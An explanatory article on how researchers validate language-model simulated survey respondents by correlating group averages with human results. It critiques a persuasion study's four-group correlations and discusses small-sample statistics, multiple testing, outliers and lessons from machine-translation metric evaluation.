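# Validating simulated survey respondents by correlating group averages with human data

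## How language models are made to answer surveys, and what their answers are compared with

A simulated respondent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word) that a researcher prompts to answer a survey as a described person would. The description, or persona, may be one line, such as "a retired teacher in Ohio who votes Republican", or the transcript of a two-hour interview with a real person. The researcher puts the questions to the model for each of hundreds or thousands of personas, then analyses the answers much as if people had given them. Researchers also call these respondents silicon samples, synthetic participants or AI surrogates.

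Simulated respondents appeal to researchers mostly because they are cheaper and faster to survey than people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, add that models do not tire and can be given scenarios that would be unethical to try on people. They list start-ups, polling companies, consulting firms and Fortune 500 companies among the interested parties. Political campaigns may follow. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, reported on simulated focus groups for testing messages. Academic uses tend to be more modest. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) recommends simulated respondents chiefly for designing surveys and testing questions before people see them. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, noted "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research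 papers" but wrote that he still could not see why anyone thinks this is a good idea.

Whether simulating survey respondents is a good idea depends on how closely the simulated answers resemble human ones, so researchers compare them with real people's answers to the same questions (human reference data). Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reported for the Pew Research Center that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, while other studies report close agreement. The findings differ partly because the studies compared different things.

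### One simulated survey, step by step

To have a language model answer a survey as a particular person, a researcher first writes a persona describing that person. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote personas in the first person by inserting facts about real survey participants into a template: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." Newer prompts are longer but have a similar structure. The one printed in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) opens with a profile of the person, tells the model to respond as that person, lists the survey questions, and ends with an answer format that a program can read. If the program cannot read the answers, it queries the model again, up to ten times.

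In an experiment, the researcher also assigns each simulated respondent at random to a condition, which is one version of the material. Here, the condition is either one of the three messages or no message. Any message goes into the prompt before the question.

The model then gives an answer, such as a number from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who instead ask the model for a probability for each answer option, and others who ask it what share of a population would pick each one.

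The same prompt can produce a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next word and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The text already in the prompt shifts the probabilities. Argyle and colleagues give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. If "come" is changed to "eat", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". A persona likewise makes some survey answers more likely than others. Researchers can run each persona several times, or run many personas once and let the random variation average out. They can also reduce the variation with a setting called temperature. Peng and colleagues got their best results at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely word nearly every time. But people often change their answer when asked the same question twice, so Chidichimo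 and colleagues argue that a simulated respondent that never does is a poor imitation of a person.

Finally, the researcher averages the model's answers within each condition or demographic category and compares the averages with the human ones.

### Where the personas come from

A demographic persona contains only the kind of facts that a census or polling firm collects. Peng and colleagues tested a version with fourteen, including age, sex, region, income, religion and party. Two people who share all fourteen get the same persona, even if they differ in other ways.

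A digital twin uses far more information, all of it from one real person. Peng and colleagues built each twin from a participant's answers to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics, which took about 145 minutes over four sessions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then put the transcripts, the participants' survey answers, or both into the prompt.

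Researchers can also invent the people a model simulates. For *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) wrote a program that assembled profiles from lists of names, education levels, careers, places and hobbies, drew ages from a bell curve between 18 and 80, and assigned each profile a stance on climate change. They used these invented participants alongside real people and simulations based on those real people. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a market-research study in which one method started with a diverse set of synthetic personas and expanded it into a larger sample.

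Researchers can check a digital twin's answers against those of the real person it simulates. Invented respondents have no human counterparts, so researchers can only compare their answers with real people's in aggregate.

### Whole sample, groups, individuals

The table below shows invented results for the cup charge. Eight people took part, two in each condition, and each has a digital twin that saw the same message. The twins' answers are in the same order as the humans'.

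| Message | Human answers | Twins' answers | Human average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Cost of litter | 6, 1 | 5, 5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Health | 7, 2 | 6, 4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| What neighbours do | 3, 7 | 7, 5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Whole sample | | | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Averaged over the whole sample, the simulated answers are one point too favourable, so a city that relied on them would overestimate how popular the charge is.

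The group averages match more closely. In both sets of answers, the control group has the lowest average and the group shown the message about neighbours has the highest. The simulation doesn't reproduce the difference between the cost and health messages, whose averages are a point apart among the humans and equal among the twins.

The individual answers are inaccurate. No twin gives the same answer as its human, and the average error is 2.25 points. Peng and colleagues convert this error into an accuracy score by dividing it by the length of the scale (6 points, from 1 to 7) and subtracting the result from 1. The twins score 0.625, only slightly better than the score of about 0.58 that answers picked at random from the scale would get on the same eight people.

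So one set of answers can be wrong about the overall level, roughly right about the order of the groups, and nearly useless for predicting individuals. The group order can be roughly right despite the poor individual predictions because averaging partly cancels the individual errors.

### Pearson's r

The usual summary of agreement between groups is the Pearson correlation, written r. It measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from 1 (a perfect rising line) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (a perfect falling line). With *k* groups, human averages *h* and simulated averages *s*, and a bar marking the mean of each list, the formula is

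$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(h_i-\bar h)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(h_i-\bar h)^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

In the table's four pairs, the human averages have a mean of 4 and differ from it by −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The simulated averages have a mean of 5 and differ from it by −1, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying these differences pair by pair gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 2, the top of the fraction. The squared differences add up to 2.5 for the human averages and 2 for the simulated ones, so the bottom of the fraction is the square root of 2.5 × 2, or about 2.24. Dividing 2 by 2.24 gives r = 0.89.

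That is a high correlation, although four points are very few to base a conclusion on. The formula subtracts each list's own mean, so r does not show that the simulated ratings average a point higher. It also divides by each list's spread, so exaggerated differences between messages do not affect r either. If the simulated averages had been 3, 5, 5 and 7, the gap between the best message and the control would have doubled, but r would still be 0.89.

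Readers also need to know what was correlated across what, because r is close to meaningless without that information. Here the data points are groups, so this is a group-level correlation. Applying the same formula to the eight people and their twins lowers r to 0.26. There are also two ways to calculate an individual-level correlation. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate across people. They note that an earlier digital-twin study reported a higher correlation, but it took one person at a time and correlated across questions. That kind of correlation can be high even for a generic persona, because some questions draw high answers from almost everybody and others draw low ones.

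### Treatment effects and standardised effects

Experimenters usually care less about the averages than about the differences between them. In the typical design, described in a Stanford University news article (2025), some participants receive a treatment, such as a text, a video or a game, and the researcher compares their opinions with those of a control group that does not receive it. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. In the cup example, the message about neighbours has an effect of 2.0 points among both the humans (5.0 − 3.0) and the twins (6.0 − 4.0). The health message has an effect of 1.5 points among the humans and 1.0 among the twins.

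Researchers often standardise effects so that they can compare results measured on different scales, such as a seven-point scale and a hundred-point scale. Cohen's *d* divides the treatment effect by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual answers from their group's average. In the control and neighbours groups, the humans' answers vary much more than their twins' do (the pooled standard deviations are 2.83 and 1.0), so the same two-point effect is *d* = 0.71 for the humans and *d* = 2.0 for the twins. A reader who saw only the standardised figures would conclude that the simulation had nearly tripled the effect.

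Peng and colleagues avoid part of this problem when they compare average answers by using Glass's Δ, which divides the gap between the simulated and human averages by the standard deviation of the human answers alone. For the whole sample in the table, the gap is 1 point and the human standard deviation is 2.56, so Δ is 0.39.

### From algorithmic fidelity to group averages

Much of the practice's vocabulary comes from Argyle and colleagues, whose 2022 preprint appeared in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They argued that a model contains many biases, each resembling the outlook of some part of the population, and that a suitable persona can select among them. This was a reply to critics who had complained that such models reproduce the biases of their training text. They named the degree of resemblance algorithmic fidelity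 and proposed four criteria for it. First, readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones. Second, readers should be able to infer the persona's main traits from the answers. Third, the answers should follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content. Fourth, the relations between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

In one of their tests, GPT-3 and real survey participants each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people then guessed whether each list was written by a person. These judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

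Argyle and colleagues also used a method they called silicon sampling to account for the fact that people who write on the internet are not representative of voters. The model estimates how likely someone of a given background is to vote a certain way, and a nationally representative survey provides the share of people with each background. Multiplying the two and adding up the results over all backgrounds gives a national estimate. The method works only as well as the model's answers for each background.

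None of the four criteria specifies a correlation between group averages as the test. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold and wanted repeated support from different data sources, measures and groups. But they disclaimed any ability to simulate a specific individual, which made groups the natural thing to compare.

Researchers also compare averages for practical reasons. Journal articles print the average for each condition, or the difference between conditions, and often nothing more detailed. A team at Stanford could test GPT-4 on 476 treatments because other researchers had already measured their effects on people. Checking individuals means recruiting them, and Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Averages are also more stable than individual answers. If individual answers have a standard deviation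 of 2 points, the average of 400 of them has a sampling error of about 0.1. When Park and colleagues' participants retook a standard American social survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Finally, someone who can fund only one of four messages mostly wants to know which one had the best average result.

Researchers then tend to treat the correlation as grounds for using the model where no human data exist. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern, known as validate-then-simulate, in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They object that a model's agreement with people where data exist, however close, provides no statistical guarantee that it will agree with them where data don't.

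## A study that correlated the averages of four persuasion strategies

In *From Synthetic to Human*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to act in more environmentally friendly ways, and whether simulated respondents could have predicted the result. They are the researchers who drew invented participants from lists of names, careers and hobbies. They posted a preprint in March 2025 and published the final version under a new title that July, in the proceedings of a conference on conversational interfaces.

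The preprint's analysis covers 1,129 real people, 1,129 language-model agents built from those people's profiles, and 1,200 agents with invented profiles. Doudkin and colleagues call the agents built from real profiles "simulated" and those with invented profiles "synthetic". The published abstract gives 1,200 in each group, but the detailed figures below come from the preprint.

### Twelve groups and nine outcomes

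Each participant, human or agent, answered a questionnaire before and after receiving one of three forms of persuasion about climate change and plastic. Some participants read a fixed text. Others had a five-round conversation with a chatbot that asked them nothing personal. The rest talked to a chatbot that first asked about their age, hobbies and other personal details, then asked what they thought about climate change and what kept them from acting, and tailored its arguments to their answers.

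Within each of the three forms, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four strategies, making twelve groups. One strategy had people picture their future selves in a sustainable world. Another appealed to moral duty and social expectations, and a third gave concrete instructions. In the "freestyle" strategy, the language model chose its own line of argument. The researchers treated the fixed text as the control, but its readers also got one of the four strategies, so no group went without persuasion.

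In a trial run with 15,000 synthetic agents, the researchers compared seven strategies and kept the four that worked best. They didn't try the other three on people, so the experiment can't show whether people would have responded to those as the agents did. The selection also makes the correlation harder to interpret, because four strategies that all did well with agents probably differ less in their effects on agents than the original seven did.

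The researchers measured nine outcomes. Three concerned attitudes: belief in climate change, support for climate policy, and how distant climate change feels. Four concerned behaviour: reported use of single-use plastic, intentions to act, sustainable consumption, and a choice among twelve products, half of them sustainable. The last two were willingness to share climate information and whether participants shared the persuasive material. The researchers measured product choice and sharing of the material only after the persuasion, and the other seven outcomes before and after.

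For each outcome, they then fitted a regression to predict a participant's second answer from the first answer, the kind of participant, and the form or strategy of persuasion. The regression gives an adjusted average for each group, which estimates the group's final average if all the groups had started at the same level. The difference between a group's adjusted average and its actual starting average may therefore not equal its actual change. On a scale with a maximum of 1, human intentions started at an average of 0.705 and had an adjusted final average of 0.720, a difference of 0.015, but the preprint gives the change as 0.007.

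### Five correlations

Doudkin and colleagues also predicted that trends among the agents would correlate significantly with trends among people. To test this, they averaged each outcome within each strategy and calculated Pearson's r across the four strategies. They did this for the answers before the persuasion, the answers afterwards, and the changes. They took a significant positive r to indicate that the patterns in the agents' answers align with those in the human data.

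The study was large enough for comparing averages. The researchers had calculated that they needed 934 participants of each kind to detect a fairly small effect, and they had more. But the correlation reduces the 1,129 people to four data points. The results section gives these coefficients:

| Outcome | Before persuasion | After persuasion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy support | 0.152 (p = 0.848) | −0.912 (p = 0.088) | |
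| Belief in climate change | | −0.891 (p = 0.109) | |
| Self-reported behaviour | 0.944 (p = 0.055) | | −0.966 (p = 0.034) |

The preprint lists the coefficient for belief among the post-persuasion scores but calls it "belief change", so it may belong in the last column. The results section gives 0.966 where the discussion section gives −0.966, and the minus sign seems to have been left out of the results by mistake. The p-values add no information beyond the coefficients, because with four groups p equals 1 minus the absolute value of r.

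None of the five coefficients shows alignment by the researchers' own rule. The only large positive one, 0.944, is for answers that participants gave before any persuasion, and the only significant one is negative. Doudkin and colleagues' interpretations of these results are not well supported. They interpret the 0.944 as an "initial approximation" of human behaviour, from which the agents then depart, and they present the negative coefficients for policy support and belief alongside their evidence that agents overestimate the effects of persuasion.

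### What a correlation before persuasion can mean

Participants were randomly assigned to the four strategies, which included a moral appeal and instructions, and answered the first questionnaire before hearing any message. The groups therefore differed only by chance at that point. With about 280 people per group, chance still produces small differences. If individual answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, a group's average will typically be about 0.06 points from the average of a very large sample.

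Medical statisticians have long warned against significance tests on such differences. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, a paper on running clinical trials, quotes Altman's 1985 objection that it is "clearly absurd" to calculate the probability that something happened by chance "when we know that it did occur by chance". Altman was writing about differences between groups, but a correlation across randomly formed groups has a similar problem, because the human averages in it differ only by chance.

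What r = 0.944 can mean therefore depends on which agents it describes. In its formula for r, the preprint labels them "synthetic", a word it uses both for the invented agents and for AI participants in general.

Suppose first that they are the invented agents, which have no connection to the human participants. If the people assigned to the moral appeal happened to use slightly more plastic than the others, nothing would make the invented agents assigned to that appeal do the same. The true correlation is therefore zero, and the observed one is a coincidence. Seven outcomes had a baseline measure, and if they were independent, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one correlation this far from zero.

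For agents built from the participants' own profiles, a high correlation could be real if each agent was in the same strategy group as the person it copied. If one group happened to include more heavy users of plastic, its agents would have heavy users' profiles too, and both averages would be higher. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), a study of how people respond to online comments, used this kind of pairing, giving each agent one participant's persona and the same information as that participant. With pairing, a high r at baseline would suggest that the profiles contain information about how much plastic people use and that the model uses it. Comparing the 1,129 people with their agents one by one would test this far better. A high r at baseline would still not show that agents respond to persuasion as people do. If the researchers instead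 assigned the agents to strategies afresh, the link between the groups disappears and r = 0.944 is again a coincidence.

### Scores after persuasion and changes in scores

Researchers who question people twice can compare groups on their final answers (post scores) or on the difference between final and first answers (change scores). These are the two options that *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* sets out for randomised trials. They can also adjust the final answers for the first ones with a regression, as Doudkin and colleagues did for their main results. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* points out that post and change scores are special cases of this adjustment. For the averages of a strategy group *s*, all three fit one formula:

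$$\text{score}_s=\text{average after}_s-b\times\text{average before}_s$$

Setting *b* to 0 gives the post score, and setting it to 1 gives the change score. The regression estimates *b* from the data.

The choice matters a lot when people barely change their answers. In the regressions on the human participants alone, *b* was about 0.97 for key outcomes. A group that happened to start 2 points above the others would be expected to finish 1.94 points above them, even if its strategy was no better. *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* explains that chance differences at baseline can bias an unadjusted comparison of final answers, by an amount that depends on how strongly first and final answers correlate.

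The invented numbers below show how this can affect r. They are average levels of support for a climate policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, under four strategies.

| Strategy | Humans before | Humans after | Human change | Agents before | Agents after | Agent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 73.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| B | 72 | 73 | 1 | 70 | 76 | 6 |
| C | 70 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 70 | 78 | 8 |
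| D | 69 | 71 | 2 | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The agents rank the four strategies in the same order as humans do, from strategy A, which raises support the least, to strategy D, which raises it the most. The correlation between the human and agent changes is exactly 1. But the people who got strategy D happened to start out the least supportive, and a gain of 2 points didn't make up for that, so the correlation between the final averages is −0.98.

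The study's coefficient of −0.912 for policy support after persuasion may mostly reflect which people were in each group, so it doesn't show that the agents ranked the strategies wrongly. The same applies to the −0.891 for belief, if belief was also measured after persuasion.

Change scores remove most of this problem. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* criticises their use where groups were not formed at random, but confirms that they give unbiased estimates in randomised experiments. Adjusting for baseline is more precise, provided that *b* is accurate for the people whose scores it adjusts. The preprint's regression for climate belief fits a single *b* of 0.70 to humans and agents together. If the value for humans is close to 0.97, that adjustment leaves about a quarter of the lucky head start in the human averages. Fitting *b* separately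 for humans and agents would fix this.

The only significant coefficient of the five, −0.966 for changes in self-reported behaviour, is more likely to reflect sampling noise than a real inverse relationship. A real one would mean that the strategies that did most to lower people's reported plastic use did least to lower the agents', and it is hard to think of a reason for that. After the impersonal chats, the average human answer had changed by only 0.0005 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and in the regression on all participants no strategy differed significantly from freestyle. The differences between human effects this small are mostly sampling noise, and r is calculated from those differences.

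### How far the answers moved

Doudkin and colleagues report negative correlations for policy support and belief, then conclude that trends point the same way for all kinds of participant but that agents overestimate the effects. The first conclusion is compatible with an r of −0.9, because support for climate policy can rise after every strategy, among people and agents alike, while the strategies that raise it most differ between the two groups. The second conclusion is also correct, but r is no evidence for it because r doesn't depend on the size of the changes.

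The evidence for overestimation comes from the averages. The next table shows how much answers changed in the comparisons of chat conditions, as a percentage of each scale's maximum.

| Outcome | Humans | Simulated (real profiles) | Synthetic (invented profiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy support | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intentions to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
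| Self-reported behaviour | 0.05 | −20.9 | −16.6 |
| Willingness to share information | −0.9 to 0.3 | up to 6.8 | 16.0 to 25.7 |

Belief in climate change followed the same pattern. In the regression, simulated agents ended up 7.5 points higher than people on the 100-point scale, and synthetic agents 11.1 points higher.

The most informative row is self-reported behaviour, which covers how much single-use plastic participants said they used. The researchers didn't expect a single session to change people's answers, and it didn't. Both kinds of agent reported using much less, which the researchers attribute to social desirability, the tendency to give answers that sound good. The agents with real profiles did worse than the invented ones on this outcome, but they came closer to the human answers on the other outcomes in the table, though the gap was still large.

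Doudkin and colleagues analysed the human data separately and found that the persuasion also had little effect on people, with two exceptions. The future-self strategy slightly raised intentions when the personalised chatbot used it (p = 0.04), and the impersonal chatbot slightly raised sustainable consumption (p = 0.034). Both may be flukes, because comparing two forms of chat with the fixed text, and three strategies with freestyle, on nine outcomes makes 45 comparisons, and about two of them would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

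The human changes were also small in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, in which participants read three comments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The overall distribution of opinions hardly changed, apart from a slight average shift towards more balanced positions. In studies like these, a simulator that predicted no change would get the size of the average effect nearly right, but its correlation with the human results would be undefined, because r can't be calculated when one list of numbers doesn't vary.

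Doudkin and colleagues' main finding, which they call a "synthetic persuasion paradox," is that persuasion significantly changes the agents' answers but barely shifts human attitudes. They still see potential in testing persuasion on agents first, but warn that agents are limited as predictors of human responses. They call for better simulations and longer trials with people. The published abstract bases these conclusions on how far the answers moved and doesn't mention the correlations.

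## What a correlation over three to twelve groups can show

When a study has only three or four groups, correlations close to 1 or −1 are common even if the simulated averages have no relation to the human ones, because so few points often fall near a straight line by chance. With only two groups, the correlation is always 1 or −1, because a straight line can be drawn through any two points. A high correlation is therefore stronger evidence of a real relationship when chance alone would rarely produce it.

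### How r behaves when there is no relationship

Student (the pen name of William Gosset) studied this question experimentally for small samples in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient* (1908). His curves for unrelated quantities were exact, as Ronald Fisher proved in 1915 with a geometric argument.

Subtracting the mean from a list of *k* group averages leaves *k* differences that add up to zero. Only *k* − 1 of them can vary freely, so the differences form a vector in a space of *k* − 1 dimensions. Pearson's r is the cosine of the angle between the human vector and the simulated one. If the two lists are unrelated, one vector points in a random direction relative to the other.

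With three groups, both arrows lie in a plane, like the hands of a clock. The correlation is above 0.9 or below −0.9 whenever the arrows are within about 26 degrees of pointing the same way or opposite ways, which is true of 29% of all angles.

With four groups, the arrows lie in three-dimensional space. If the simulated arrow points at the north pole of a globe with a radius of 1, the human arrow hits the globe at a random place, and r is the height of that place above or below the plane of the equator. Archimedes showed that cutting a sphere into slices of equal thickness divides its surface into equal areas, so every height is equally likely, and a correlation between 0.9 and 1 is as likely as one between 0 and 0.1.

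For *k* groups, the places at height r form a ring of radius √(1−r²). The size of the ring is proportional to that radius to the power *k* − 3, and the slant of the surface multiplies it by 1/√(1−r²). Together they give the density of r, which describes how likely each value is:

$$f(r)\propto(1-r^2)^{(k-4)/2}$$

The Python library SciPy uses this formula to calculate the p-values of correlations. For three groups the exponent is −½, so values near −1 and 1 are the most common. For four groups it is 0, which makes the distribution flat, and for five it is ½, which makes the distribution half an ellipse. With more groups, values concentrate more around zero. The last column of the table shows how large r must be, whether positive or negative, to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

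| Groups | Shape of the distribution | Chance that r is beyond ±0.5 | Chance that r is beyond ±0.9 | Two-sided 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | piled up at −1 and 1 | 67% | 29% | 0.997 |
| 4 | flat | 50% | 10% | 0.950 |
| 5 | half-ellipse | 39% | 4% | 0.878 |
| 6 | parabola | 31% | 1% | 0.811 |
| 10 | hump around 0 | 14% | 0.04% | 0.632 |
| 12 | narrower hump | 10% | 0.007% | 0.576 |

These figures assume that the averages in at least one of the two lists are independent draws from a single normal distribution. This roughly holds when human averages differ only by sampling noise and the groups are similar in size, as in the questionnaires that people in the four-strategy study filled in before any persuasion. But it is far from true when one message works much better than the others.

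### P-values and intervals

A two-sided p-value is the share of the distribution that lies at least as far from zero as the observed r. When the distribution is flat, that share is 1 − |r|. The five p-values that Doudkin and colleagues report follow this rule to within 0.001. The match confirms that they calculated the correlation over four strategies, not over the twelve combinations of strategy and form of persuasion. Over twelve groups, their r of 0.152 would have a p-value of about 0.64 instead of 0.848.

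In the cup-charge example, the simulated and human averages for the four groups had a correlation of 0.89, but with so few groups the p-value is 0.11. A simulator whose averages were unrelated to the human averages would get a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in nine.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value, because it gives the range of true correlations that are compatible with the data. Fisher's method first stretches the scale of r so that the sampling error is roughly the same everywhere:

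$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k-3}}$$

For r = 0.95, z is 1.83. With four groups the standard error is 1, so the 95% interval for z is 1.83 ± 1.96. Converted back to r, the interval runs from about −0.13, a weak negative correlation, to 0.999, an almost perfect positive one. With twelve groups the standard error is a third, and the interval for the same r runs from 0.83 to 0.99. With three groups the standard error formula divides by zero, so it gives no interval.

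Fisher's method is an approximation, and it is less accurate with only four groups. By the exact test, r = 0.95 is right on the 5% threshold, so the lower end of its interval should be zero, not −0.13. The difference hardly matters when the interval is this wide.

With few groups, it is also easy to miss a good simulator. If the true correlation across all the messages a researcher might have tested is 0.8, a study of four messages would find a significant positive correlation only about one time in four, while a study of twelve would do so more than nine times in ten. A significance test over four groups is therefore weak evidence about the simulator, whether or not the correlation passes.

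### Comparing only the order of the groups

A researcher who doubts the assumption of normality can use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the averages from lowest to highest and calculates r from the ranks.

Four groups can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If the simulated order is random, each is equally likely. One matches the human order perfectly and one reverses it, so even perfect agreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. No rank correlation over four groups can therefore reach the 5% level in a two-sided test. Pearson's r can reach that level because it also uses the distances between the averages, and its test assumes a particular distribution for them, which four points are too few to check.

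Five groups can be ranked in 120 orders, and if the simulator's ranking matches the human ranking exactly, the p-value is 0.017. A single swap of two neighbouring groups raises it to 0.083. With six groups, the simulator can swap two separate pairs of neighbours and the p-value is still 0.033.

Researchers who decide beforehand to count only positive correlations can use a one-sided test, which halves these p-values. Perfect order over four groups is then just significant (p = 0.042), and the threshold for Pearson's r drops from 0.95 to 0.90. This is a reasonable choice for a validation study, because only a positive correlation would support the simulator. But the researchers can't then treat a strong negative correlation as a finding.

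Someone who only wants to know the best of four messages should remember that a guess is right a quarter of the time.

### Many correlations from one study

The chances in the table apply to a single correlation, but most studies allow many. In the four-strategy study, seven outcomes allow three correlations each (before, after and change) and the other two allow one each. That makes 23 correlations for each of the two kinds of agent compared with people, or 46 in total.

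If agents and people were unrelated, 10% of the 46 correlations, or between four and five, would be expected to lie beyond ±0.9. That expected number is the same even though some of the correlations overlap, such as those for a change score and the final score used to calculate it. The preprint reports five correlations, three of them beyond ±0.9. It isn't clear how many the researchers calculated, but they evidently looked at more than five, because they write that self-reported behaviour was the only behavioural outcome that came close to significance. Three correlations of that size are no more than chance would be expected to produce among 46.

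The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple tests, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 46 tests over four groups, r would have to exceed 0.9989 in absolute value. The study's one significant correlation, −0.966, has a p-value of 0.034 and would not pass this correction even if the researchers had run only two tests.

The same thing happens when researchers try several models or prompts and report the best. If ten versions of a simulator guess independently about the same four messages, each has a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.9, so there is a 40% chance that at least one gets there. A researcher who calls that version validated has chosen it because it guessed well by luck, and testing it on new groups would show this.

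### How one extreme group can create or destroy a correlation

Pearson's r multiplies differences from the mean, so a group far from the others affects r much more than the others do. The invented averages below show support for a charge on disposable cups, on a scale from 1 to 7, among people and in two simulations.

| Group | Humans | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
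| Message A | 4.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Message B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Message C | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Message D | 4.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| r over all five groups | | 0.99 | −0.93 |
| r over the four messages | | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Simulation 1 is right only that any message works much better than none. It doesn't help in choosing between the messages, even though its correlation of 0.99 easily passes the 5% threshold for five groups. Simulation 2 is badly wrong about people who see no message but ranks the four messages perfectly.

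Both correlations over all five groups are calculated correctly, but neither shows which message to use. In an experiment with a single control group, researchers can avoid this problem by correlating treatment effects. Subtracting the control average from each message's average shifts them all equally, so r over the four effects equals r over the four messages' averages, which leaves out the control. This doesn't help if the extreme group is one of the messages.

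Demographic groups can have the same problem. If the groups include Republicans and Democrats and the question is about a partisan issue, their averages will probably be far apart, with the other groups' averages in between. A model that correctly predicts which party is more in favour will then get a high r, even if it predicts differences by age or region poorly.

### What happened in machine translation

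Machine translation researchers have correlated averages over small numbers of groups for much longer. Human ratings of translations are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers use automatic metrics, which are programs that score a translation. To check a metric, they average its scores for each translation system, do the same with human ratings, and correlate the two sets of averages. The translation systems correspond to the groups in a survey, and the metric to the simulated respondents.

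The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics with human judgements since 2007. In 2019, the leading metrics typically had very high correlations with human judgements across all translation systems, some around 0.9. For seven of 18 language pairs, however, the correlation fell towards zero or below as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best four systems. The metrics seemed to distinguish bad translations from good ones, but not good ones from each other.

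Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that four systems are too few to support that conclusion. They ranked the systems by human score, then calculated each metric's correlation with the human scores over every four consecutive systems. For German-to-English translation, two common metrics, BLEU and chrF, had a correlation of 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over the top four, even though the two sets share three systems. A third metric, ESIM, showed the opposite pattern. Correlations over larger sets were steadier and showed no consistent decline as quality rose.

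Mathur and colleagues also found real cases of the problem in the table above. Two of the 22 systems that translated from English to German were much worse than the rest. The metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 over all 22 systems, and −0.01 without those two. From English to Russian, the same metric gave one poor system a very high score, which lowered the correlation from 0.13 to −0.77.

To find such outliers, they measure how far each system's human score is from the median, then divide by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They set aside any system whose result is above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the cup-charge table, the group with no message scores −14 and none of the others exceeds 1.4. They ignore the metric's own scores here because a system on which the metric and people disagree is evidence about the metric. For the same reason, they advise against reporting only the correlation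 computed without outliers, since it hides any large error in the metric's scores for them. Reporting both correlations, as the table does, avoids this.

Partly because of these findings, WMT switched its main measure for whole systems in 2021 from Pearson's r to pairwise accuracy, which is the share of system pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. In the cup-charge table, Simulation 1 has a pairwise accuracy of 70% (counting a tie as half right) and Simulation 2 has 60%. Both simulations were partly successful, and these figures summarize them more sensibly than their correlations of 0.99 and −0.93 do.

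Pairwise accuracy has a weakness too, because it treats a tiny difference between two systems like a huge one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, therefore proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which also compares how certain each preference is. For each pair of systems *i* and *j*, they calculate a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that *i* is better, once from the human ratings (*p^h*) and once from the metric (*p^m*). The score is the average agreement over all pairs:

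$$\text{SPA}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\right|\right)$$

If human ratings clearly favor one system (p = 0.01) and the metric's scores barely favor it (p = 0.40), the pair counts for 0.61 instead of a full point. An extreme system has limited influence, because a p-value can't go below 0 or above 1. Thompson and colleagues found that, with this measure, the ranking of metrics changed less when they left out some of the translation systems, and 31% more of the comparisons between metrics were significant.

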